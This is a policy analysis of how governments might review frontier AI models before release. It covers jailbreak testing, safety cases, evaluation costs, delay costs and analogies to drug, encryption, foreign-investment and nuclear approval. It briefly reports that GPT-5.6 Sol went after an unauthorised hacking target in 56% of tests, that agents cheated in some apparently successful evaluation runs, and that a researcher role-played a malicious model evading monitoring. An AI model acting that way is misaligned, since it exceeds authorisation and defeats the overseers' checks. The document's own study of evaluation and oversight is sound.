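The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will get in use. Determined attackers break both assumptions, because they learn from each refusal and concentrate on whatever comes closest to working. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the failure rate for that method may be close to 100% even though the average in testing was under 1%. Testers can also overestimate how much evidence they have, since 300 rewordings of one request are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

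OpenAI tries to account for this by using automated attackers that adapt during a conversation, and by giving the model credit only if it provides no harmful help in any of n attempts, which is a much stricter measure than an average. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, it would get through ten independent attempts without a failure only 41% of the time. The requests were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI adds other layers of protection in its products, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they do show how quickly the chance of a failure grows when an attacker can keep trying, even if the average refusal rate is high.

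A regulator could instead base the standard on effort. For example, it could require that a model's safeguards withstand a given number of hours of attack by a team of a given skill. A developer could get a fair idea of the result beforehand by hiring a similar team. But Fable 5's safeguards still had a gap after thousands of hours of testing.

The standard also has to define what counts as a failure. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious that gap was. In September, OpenAI was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Without one, reviewers who agree on what a model did could still disagree about whether it failed.

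Safeguards also vary between versions of a model. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests. A safeguard standard would have to apply to each version separately, and the professional version might fail even if the public one passed.

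### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

To measure how much danger a model adds, a reviewer has to choose a baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 developers' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes several. OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which brings other companies' models into the comparison.

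A fixed baseline such as 2021 lets a developer plan, because nothing its rivals do will change the baseline. But a model could fail for giving help that anyone can already get from a free model, and blocking its release would protect nobody.

A moving baseline avoids this but makes the answer depend on the date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It was on general sale by June. Judged by that test alone, a general release of the April version of Mythos would have added a great deal of risk in April but little in June. Companies would have a reason to wait for a rival to go first, because only the first to reach an ability would fail the standard.

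A moving baseline also lets small increases add up. If each release could be 10% more dangerous than the best model already available, the tenth release could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original baseline.

Open-weight models matter most for the baseline because nobody can withdraw them. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that they were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber ability. It later found a narrower gap, but warned that open-weight models might not match the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. If they do catch up within about six months, a marginal-risk standard would justify blocking a closed model for only about that long.

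Nobody has a unit for added risk across all these dangers, so a general limit on it would mean little. The comparison is more useful when a reviewer is considering a particular restriction. The reviewer can give the same task to models already on sale, as Anthropic did in June, and explain what the restricted model can do that those models can't.

### A number or a reasoned argument

A numerical standard sets a pass mark on a defined test, as China does for chatbots' answers. A developer can run the test and predict the result, and an official has little room to favour one company over another. But the developer can also train for the test, and a passing score means less as models change.

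The alternative is a safety argument, often called a safety case, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. The developer claims that a model is safe enough to release in a particular way, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Experts then judge whether the argument holds.

OpenAI's reasoning about Astra roughly follows this pattern. It identified two ways the model could cause severe harm: malicious users could misuse it, or it could take actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and limits on access to guard against misuse, and on training and monitors that can stop the model to guard against unauthorised actions. As part of its evidence, it gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never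 did.

An outside expert could question each step. By the 3/n rule, for instance, "never" is much stronger evidence after 3,000 tests than after 30. A pass mark on a single test would leave out most of these questions. But the argument ends in a judgement that the safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently", and in this case the company judged its own product. If a government reviewer made that judgement, the developer would know what it had to address but not how much evidence would satisfy the reviewer.

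Developers disagree about whether thresholds should be numerical or qualitative. METR notes that xAI and Magic emphasise numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires risk levels that are "measurable". California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those are.

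A reviewer could use both capability tests and safety arguments. A model that scored clearly below the threshold on a published set of tests would need no further argument, while the developer of a stronger model would have to submit a safety argument covering a fixed list of questions. Most developers could then predict the decision from their test scores. The few companies at the frontier would still depend on expert judgement, but they could learn from earlier decisions if the reviewer published its reasons.

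### Better evidence and shared measurements

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes changes to the evidence behind the NSA's decisions. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would test models against the classified benchmark. For each part of the benchmark, they would report that a model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined", and describe their methods, results and the model's limitations. They would also keep full logs of the tests. The NSA's director would still make the decision, but would use a record produced by another organisation. The memo estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million.

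The "undetermined" finding is a good idea because it lets testers admit that a model's failure may not prove much. But the memo attaches no consequence to it, so the director would decide what it means. The centres don't rely on developers for money, but they work under the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". Their classified reports would go to the sponsoring agency, which might not show them to the developer. Officials use this benchmark only to decide whether a model is covered, so better measurement would make that decision more reliable but wouldn't create a release standard.

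The memo's second proposal would help outsiders more directly. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after taking public comments. An organisation would have to:

- name a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure that early access would serve;
- have enough security to protect the model;
- offer a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage;
- log its use of the model and take responsibility for it.

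A business relationship with the developer could not be the reason for choosing a partner. People could disagree about whether an organisation meets the third criterion, but the organisation could check itself against the other three before applying.

Reviewers don't yet have a common set of measurements. The Frontier Model Forum has published a classification of pre-deployment tests and a set of reporting tiers for biology tests, but both have "preliminary" in their titles. Researchers also disagree about how to score the same test. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, couldn't accurately trace an attack to the flaw behind it, so it used its own method. It also changed how it scored ExploitBench between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which slightly raised the scores. The AI Security Institute has published results on the Zero Energy network only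 for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet compare them with Anthropic's or Google's.

Agreeing on what to report should be easier than agreeing on how much danger is acceptable. Every capability result could come with the number of attempts, the tools, the budget, the human baseline and whether the safeguards were on. For safeguard results, the report could include the number of trials, who designed them and what counted as a failure. A developer could then compare its model with those that reviewers had already cleared or restricted, even before anyone agreed on a pass mark.

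## Does review cost more as models grow more capable?

Testing costs more as models grow more capable, because harder tests take more computing time to run and more expert time to build and check. But delaying the release of a finished model may cost its developer far more than the testing does. The burden of review therefore depends mostly on how long the delay lasts.

### Computing time

Longer tasks need more tokens. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The relationship is roughly

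tokens ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The institute has checked this only for hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

In February, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the number of tokens needed to test a model at the limit of its ability grows by a factor of about 3.5 to 6 each year. The cost grows more slowly if tokens get cheaper. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that even as the price of a given level of ability fell, the total cost of running benchmarks was rising because evaluators wanted to test larger models that reasoned at greater length.

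A reviewer can save money by capping the number of tokens, but the test will then miss some of what the model can do. The strongest models could manage hacking tasks of about two hours at 80% reliability with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Under a release standard with a ten-hour limit, these models would pass if tested with 2.5 million tokens but fail with 50 million.

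Extra computing improves models' results more in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on seven benchmarks in which models had far larger computing budgets than usual. On a set of medical questions, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Hacking, the only ability that Executive Order 14409 covers, is therefore among the more expensive to measure.

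Much of the money spent on testing a model goes on tasks it fails, because it keeps trying until its budget runs out. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 per task it solved and $664 per task it failed. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into a form that software can check, cost $125,606 to run on nine models. More than half of that went on 125 tasks, out of 341, that at most one model could solve. A safety reviewer can't skip such tasks, because they show where a model's ability ends.

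Showing that a model can't do something costs even more. Under the 3/n rule, a model must fail 300 attempts in a row to show that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. At $664 per failure, testing a single task costs about $200,000.

The average cost per task was $10.80 in July, in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), and $48.40 in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, published in October. The later version used different tasks and models, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of capability alone.

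Other evidence suggests that stronger models aren't always more expensive to test. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared models on AI research tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that frontier models used only 42% as many tokens as weaker models on the easiest tasks. The saving shrank on harder tasks and didn't fully offset the higher price of a frontier model's tokens. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) surveyed tests on realistic projects and found costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear link to difficulty.

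Some tests remain cheap. Running the forty finance tasks in *CFAgentBench* (2026) five times each would cost about $35 to $57 for a frontier model. By contrast, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running the benchmarks eight times to measure how reliably the models perform would raise that to about $320,000.

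### Experts and human comparisons

For many tests, staff cost more than computing. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, or roughly $168 an hour. A demanding test can take months of staff time. The Zero Energy network, for example, took five months to build.

Building new tests will probably be a permanent cost of review. IFP assumes that tests "can run for many years" before they need major updates, which would let the government later move staff from building tests to running them. But models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. METR enlarged a set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, and by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models could already do nearly all of them.

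Timing people on tasks for comparison also gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The resulting measurements are imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729 minutes.

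In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein explained why these comparisons are difficult to run. People may fail because they lack experience with a particular tool, get bored, or give up early in the hope of getting an easier task. METR pays bonuses for success and uses only the successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes. Rein also said that running a model on long tasks was at least ten times cheaper than hiring an expert, though he expected very long tasks to become expensive.

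Paying people $168 an hour to complete each of 30 week-long tasks three times would cost about $600,000, even if no attempt failed. Some comparisons have no natural endpoint. METR (2026) estimated that, in a public contest to train a small language model faster, each further 1% improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

Reviewers also have to check how a model got its result. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it guessed by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents had cheated in some runs that appeared successful. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a researcher on the same project spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious model trying to evade the company's monitoring. Automated tests can't easily replace that kind of work.

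Audits of whole companies give a rough idea of what a thorough examination costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest of its four levels of assurance, $1 million or more for the next, and several million dollars a year for the two highest, which need continuous access. It describes these figures as very uncertain.

Costs will also rise if the government reviews dangers besides hacking. Biology and automated AI research would each need their own tests and specialists, and few of the existing hacking tests would help.

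### The government's budget

CAISI has $15 million for 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. At $350,000 per person, that would pay for about 43 technical employees, compared with more than 100 at Britain's institute, and leave nothing for computing.

| Budget | Amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $15 million | IFP |
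| House committee bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Roll Call |
| Basic version of CAISI | $26 million | IFP |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
| CAISI able to do all its assigned work | $84 million | IFP |
| Proposed minimum for mandatory vetting | $100 million | Third Way |
| Enlarged centre with secure computing | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | FAS |

The last estimate comes from *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. The set-up cost alone is at least ten times CAISI's current budget, which shows how much secure facilities could add to the cost of review.

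Congress doesn't know how much the work should cost. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the House bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say what the right amount was. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the 2027 funding bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

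CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Even with more money, CAISI won't get experienced reviewers quickly if the leaders who hire them keep changing.

Staff account for most of IFP's $84 million. IFP sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $6 million. If the computing needed grew 3.5-fold a year and token prices stayed the same, computing alone would cost more than $84 million in a little over two years. Falling prices should slow this growth, but a fixed budget would still cover less each year.

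### Ways to make testing cheaper

Evaluators can share software, which saves engineers from rebuilding the same tools and makes results easier to compare. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of tests, for others to use. It has also moved its own tests to Inspect, an open-source tool from the British institute.

Evaluators can also share results. Hugging Face notes that a developer, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same test on the same model because earlier evaluators published only a final score. If evaluators published full records in a common format, the next group could check those records and spend its money on new tests. Hugging Face thinks that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the techniques for shortening tests combined.

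Researchers have shortened ordinary question sets enough to cut computing 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the best reduction is 2- to 3.5-fold, achieved by keeping only the tasks that past models passed 30% to 70% of the time. This method ranks models well, but it drops the hardest tasks, so it is poor at showing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

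A reviewer could reuse results across versions of a model. For example, one capability evaluation would have covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although each set of safeguards would have needed its own tests. Results are harder to reuse between generations. The British institute found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

The institute is also trying to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large budget, and to find the point at which more computing stops revealing new abilities. METR has taken a more expensive approach. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked it for cost figures, he learned that its headline numbers measure the best performance it can get from a model, regardless of cost.

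Automation could lower the price of each test, but *Frontier AI Auditing* expects the stakes to rise too, which may justify spending the savings on more testing. Reviewers will probably do this, for example by running a hacking test twice if its price halves.

### Ball's argument about delay

Dean Ball argues that developers spend enormous sums training a frontier model and earn back much of the money in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay therefore cuts into a "narrow window". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on 26 June. OpenAI had recently hired Ball as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, so he had an interest in the outcome.

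Ball also argues that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to almost the whole world. He writes that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve about 100 companies chosen by the government. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad.

One reply is that a review needn't delay a release if it happens before the planned date. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes Dave Kasten, who called the 30-day review a "reasonable compromise" and noted that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Reviewers could have tested the model during that month.

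Testing an early version of a model works better for capabilities than for safeguards, which developers often finish last. It also conflicts with the reported request for nearly launch-ready models. The government could test an early version's capabilities, then spend a few days testing the final safeguards. Testing two versions would cost more but would shorten the wait before launch.

A developer also doesn't lose all the revenue it would have earned during a delay, because many customers keep paying for its previous model and some buy the new one later. How much it loses depends on whether its competitors have to wait too. Suppose a model would lead the market for 120 days before a rival overtook it. If only that model waits 30 days, it loses a quarter of its lead. If the rival also waits 30 days, the lead starts later but lasts just as long.

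Uneven treatment is therefore especially expensive. In June, Anthropic lost sales of Fable 5 while OpenAI continued to sell GPT-5.5. Reviewing all American developers equally would prevent this but would still give an advantage to foreign developers who didn't take part.

### How testing and delay compare

The yearly cost of review can be written as

n(e + dv)

where n is the number of reviews, e is the cost of testing one model, d is the number of days by which review delays its release, and v is the value lost per day. The figures below are assumptions for illustration. Two million dollars for testing is in line with the estimates for a fairly demanding audit, but Ball gives no figure for the value of a day, and $10 million is a guess.

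| Case | n | e | d | v | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | $2 million | 30 | $10 million | $3.62 billion |
| Testing costs twice as much | 12 | $4 million | 30 | $10 million | $3.65 billion |
| Delay falls to a week | 12 | $2 million | 7 | $10 million | $864 million |
| Twice as many reviews | 24 | $2 million | 30 | $10 million | $7.25 billion |
| A day is worth less | 12 | $2 million | 30 | $1 million | $384 million |
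| Review finishes before the planned release | 12 | $2 million | 0 | $10 million | $24 million |

Doubling the cost of testing adds $24 million a year, while cutting the delay to a week saves $2.76 billion. On these figures, spending another $2 million on a review is worthwhile if it shortens the delay by more than about five hours. If raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million shortened the average delay by 14 hours, the benefit would cover the cost. But taxpayers would pay for the larger budget, while developers and their customers would get most of the benefit.

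The result depends heavily on v. With a 30-day delay, testing costs more than waiting only if a day is worth less than about $67,000. That could be true of a minor update or a model a company gives away. A staged release costs less than a full block because some customers can already use the model. But v should include losses to users, such as a security team that could have used the new model to fix its software.

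The cost of testing could also become significant, but it would have to reach $300 million per model to equal the cost of delay in the starting case. If the entire $2 million cost of testing grew sixfold a year, it would reach that level in a little under three years. It would probably take much longer, because computing is only part of the cost and tokens are getting cheaper.

The formula leaves out the harm that review prevents. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, review in the starting case breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by about 0.36 percentage points. A government choosing between a week and 30 days should count only the costs and benefits of the extra 23 days, which would have to lower the chance by a further 0.28 points to break even.

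Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of a rare event, but supporters of a long review can still explain what testers would do with the extra three weeks. Computing time alone is a weak reason, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days and testers can do many runs at once. Stronger reasons include giving human attackers time to look for gaps in the safeguards and letting trusted partners repair their systems before the public gets the model.

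### Tiers and lighter reviews

A government could give every covered model a short test and keep the full review for those whose results raise concern. Suppose nine of the 12 models in the starting case pass a three-day test that costs $200,000 per model, and the other three go through the full 30 days. The yearly cost falls from $3.62 billion to about $1.18 billion. The saving depends on sorting the models correctly, and a dangerous model that passed the short test would get no further examination.

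Reviews of companies could also have tiers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways for an outsider to check whether a developer follows its own safety policy: minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends its lowest audit level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the next level for the most advanced ones. A developer with a recent, thorough audit might reasonably get a shorter review of its next model, although neither system was meant to sort models.

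For a small update, a reviewer could repeat only the tests whose results are most likely to have changed, plus a random sample of the rest. The reviewer should compare the update with the last fully reviewed version. Otherwise a developer could split a large improvement into small updates, each of which seemed minor compared with the previous version.

### Quarterly assessment

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, has suggested making public release less important as a checkpoint. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she proposed assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, "say, quarterly". She argued that any test required before release is likely to be rushed because companies have strong reasons to launch quickly. Regular assessment would also cover models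 that a company uses but never releases.

Assessing companies quarterly instead of reviewing each release wouldn't greatly reduce the number of reviews. Five companies would need 20 assessments a year, compared with 24 releases a year at the pace Neil Chilson counted. The saving would come from removing the delay to releases. At $2 million each, the assessments would cost $40 million a year.

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) appeared in May, about two months after the assessment period ended. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026, so even a specialist organisation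 was not yet doing these assessments quarterly.

The companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and could remove private information from the public report. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. A government assessor with legal access would depend less on their goodwill.

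METR considers regular assessment more promising than testing a single model at release for addressing the risk that a company's own AI agents act against its wishes. Regular assessment is less suited to preventing misuse by the public, because millions of people get access to a model when it is released. A company could also finish a much stronger model the day after an assessment and release it long before the next one. A short check before release, applied only to models clearly more capable than the last one assessed, would close that gap.

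### Fees and fixed costs

Developers could pay for review through fees, as drug companies do. If fees from 12 reviews a year covered an $84 million budget for CAISI, each review would cost $7 million. In the starting case, one day is worth more than that, so a developer would gain by paying if the fee got its model through review a day sooner.

Fees can make a reviewer dependent on the companies it reviews. Third Way warns that private verifiers could become "rubber stamps" because the laboratories they audit would pay them. The risk is smaller if the fee goes to a government fund and the developer can't choose its reviewer. But fee income would fluctuate with the number of releases, while the government has to pay its experts and maintain secure facilities even in years with few releases, so Congress would need to cover part of the fixed cost.

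A flat fee would favour large developers. A $2 million fee is 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million, and 0.04% for one that earns $5 billion. The fee alone probably wouldn't stop a company from building frontier models, since Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. But Third Way wants vetting to be light enough not to deter responsible competitors, and a fee that rose with revenue would help.

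The delay would usually hurt a small developer more than a large one. A large company can sell its previous model while it waits and spare engineers to answer the reviewers' questions, as OpenAI did when it kept experts in Washington. A start-up with one product may have no other income and need the same few engineers to finish the model. A fixed deadline would help such a company more than a lower fee.

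The cost of testing also limits who can check the government's work. Hugging Face estimates that one run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. It estimates that testing six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. Few universities can afford that, so without public funding or shared test records, outsiders would have little to compare with the government's conclusions.

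## What have other industries' approval systems shown about clarity and cost?

The United States reviews new medicines, encryption exports, foreign takeovers, nuclear reactors and aircraft designs before companies can go ahead. Some of these systems have numerical standards, while others barely define a standard. All have run for decades, long enough to show how companies and reviewers behave under the rules.

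### Drug approval: a broad standard with fees and target dates

To sell a new medicine, a company must show the FDA that it is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962 and said the evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the law doesn't specify how many patients a trial needs or how large the benefit must be.

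Companies learn most of what the FDA expects from the agency itself before they apply. The agency publishes guidance on particular diseases and meets with companies before human trials begin, before the large final trials, and before the application. A company can ask the agency to agree in writing to a trial's design. Once it agrees, the FDA can back out only if a serious scientific problem emerges. The company then knows what kind of result the reviewers want, though not how the trial will turn out.

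For years the main complaint about the FDA's drug reviews was delay. In 1992, after pressure from AIDS activists and drug companies, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay a fee with each application (about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 if it includes clinical data), and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to target dates. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, gives the targets as ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. It also reports average review times before and after the act. Olson (2002), then at Yale, reports averages for the years before the act, and the FDA reports medians for both periods.

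| Period | Measure | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | Average | About 30 months | Olson |
| 1992 | Average | 27 months | Friends of Cancer Research |
| 1992 | Median | 22 months | FDA |
| 1999 | Median | Under 12 months | FDA |
| 2012 | Average | 13.3 months | Friends of Cancer Research |

The FDA's average and median review times each fell by roughly half. The two measures shouldn't be compared with each other, because a few very slow cases pull up the average. The fees probably don't explain the whole drop, since the FDA had started to speed up AIDS drugs before 1992. But they paid for more reviewers, and the agency met most of the targets it had accepted in return.

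Faster review might have let more dangerous drugs through. Congress asked its auditors to investigate, and GAO (2002) found that the rate of safety withdrawals was somewhat higher after the act than before, though the size of the difference depended on the years compared. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had safety problems more often than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, but the concern is plausible because a deadline gives reviewers a reason to stop asking questions.

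The target date doesn't force the FDA to approve a drug. The agency can meet the date by sending the application back with a list of what is missing. If it misses the date, the company still can't sell the drug. The default therefore protects patients, and the company bears the cost of waiting.

Even some opponents of licensing prefer this kind of predictability to the export controls imposed on Anthropic in June. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the newsletter Out of Control, warns against FDA-style approval of AI models but calls the unexplained controls "far worse".

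### Encryption exports: published numbers and self-classification

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls its export, mostly by published technical limits. The current rule, BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, singles out network equipment with keys longer than 80 bits if, for example, it:

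- carries at least 250 megabits of encrypted traffic a second over long-distance networks;
- sends data by satellite at more than 10 megabits a second;
- encrypts calls or messages for more than 2,500 endpoints.

An engineer can check a product's specification sheet against these limits. Most products fall outside the sensitive categories, so the company classifies them itself, exports them immediately and, in many cases, sends BIS a yearly report. For a sensitive product, the company files a technical questionnaire and waits 30 days. If BIS hasn't objected by then, the company may export to the customers the rule allows. It can export to most customers in allied countries without waiting. BIS charges no fee, so a company pays only for its own paperwork.

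A request can take longer than 30 days because BIS may put it on hold to get more information or "for any other reason necessary to ensure an accurate classification", and time on hold doesn't count. If AI reviews had a similar time limit, developers would want a limit on the number and length of holds.

The rule handles updates well. Patches, upgrades and new releases don't need a fresh request unless they change the encryption algorithm or the data rate that determines a product's category. This would be harder to do for AI models, because a small update can add an ability without changing the specifications.

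BIS arrived at this fairly light system slowly. Until 1996 the government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and from 1992 it readily allowed exports only of products with short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed computers. In 1998 EFF, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. EFF also fought the controls in court, where judges came to treat software as speech that the First Amendment protects.

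Foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American firms couldn't export. In January 2000, the US government let companies export most retail encryption products after a single technical review. In 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the 30-day wait for most of the remaining products with registration and self-classification. Its guidance described these products as mainly low-end ones and those outside network infrastructure.

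The old limits were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they left Americans less secure as well, because software makers kept supporting the weak export versions for compatibility. In 2015, some 15 years after officials abandoned the limits, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using those versions.

A numerical limit is therefore easy to follow but can become pointless or even harmful if officials don't revise it. The encryption rule also has a category without numbers, network penetration tools, which it defines as products capable of "attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" networks. That ability is close to the one that worries reviewers of AI models. For these tools, BIS relies on a description and an individual request. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, helps review the requests,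 so an intelligence agency can evidently work with public criteria.

### Foreign takeovers: an undefined standard on a clock

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) decides whether a foreign investment in an American business threatens national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and offices are regular members. The law doesn't define national security. It lists ten factors, such as the effect on critical technologies, and an eleventh that covers any others the president or the committee "may determine to be appropriate". That wording is about as vague as the terms in the 2026 AI framework that confused the people briefed on it.

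The timetable is much more precise. The committee has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Parties pay a filing fee that rises with the size of the deal, up to $300,000. They can instead file a short declaration for free, and the committee must answer it within 30 days.

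In 2025 the committee reviewed 207 full notices and investigated 114 of them. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of those, which starts a new review period. About half of the investigations ended in a withdrawal. Most withdrawals came after the committee told the parties that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) calculates that the share of notices refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025.

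The committee meets its deadlines partly because the companies restart them. A company can refuse, but if it insists on a decision by day 90, it risks an unfavorable one. An AI developer in a voluntary review would be in much the same position if it feared export controls.

Official averages also understate the wait because they leave out days when a government shutdown stopped the clock. Shutdowns stopped it for more than 120 days in total on cases from 2025. The committee could not resume counting on deals under review last October until Congress passed a budget.

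Companies put up with all this partly because clearance gives a deal a "safe harbor", which prevents the government from reopening it unless the parties misled the committee or broke an agreement. Many therefore file even when the law doesn't require it. Others try the short declaration first. Of the 140 declarations in 2025, the committee cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. In another 11, it said it couldn't reach a conclusion. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that this left the parties without a safe harbor after a month's wait.

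A government can reduce the uncertainty without defining national security. Parties can submit a draft notice, and in 2025 the committee commented on these within 5.35 business days on average. The Treasury has also started a pilot programme that collects information from frequent investors before they have a deal to submit. A reviewer of AI models could likewise collect information about a developer's security practices before the developer has a model to submit, because those practices change less often than its models.

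But a timetable doesn't make the decision itself predictable. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal in June, on terms that gave the government a say in the company's decisions. The terms had changed, so the two presidents weren't judging quite the same deal, but a buyer reading the law in 2024 could hardly have predicted either result. A 2014 court ruling does at least let parties see the unclassified evidence against them.

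### Nuclear licensing: requirements that changed during construction

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor if it provides "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The commission spells out what that means in many detailed rules, some of them open-ended. For example, operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", so they may have to reduce it even when it is already below the legal limit.

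The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to review and license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Applicants pay for review by the hour, and *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the standard rate at $337, up from $318. The commission expects fees to cover about $819 million of its $971.5 million budget. The rate rose mainly because staff had left, which spread the agency's overheads over fewer working hours. Cutting staff at a fee-funded reviewer can therefore raise the hourly price of review while also slowing it.

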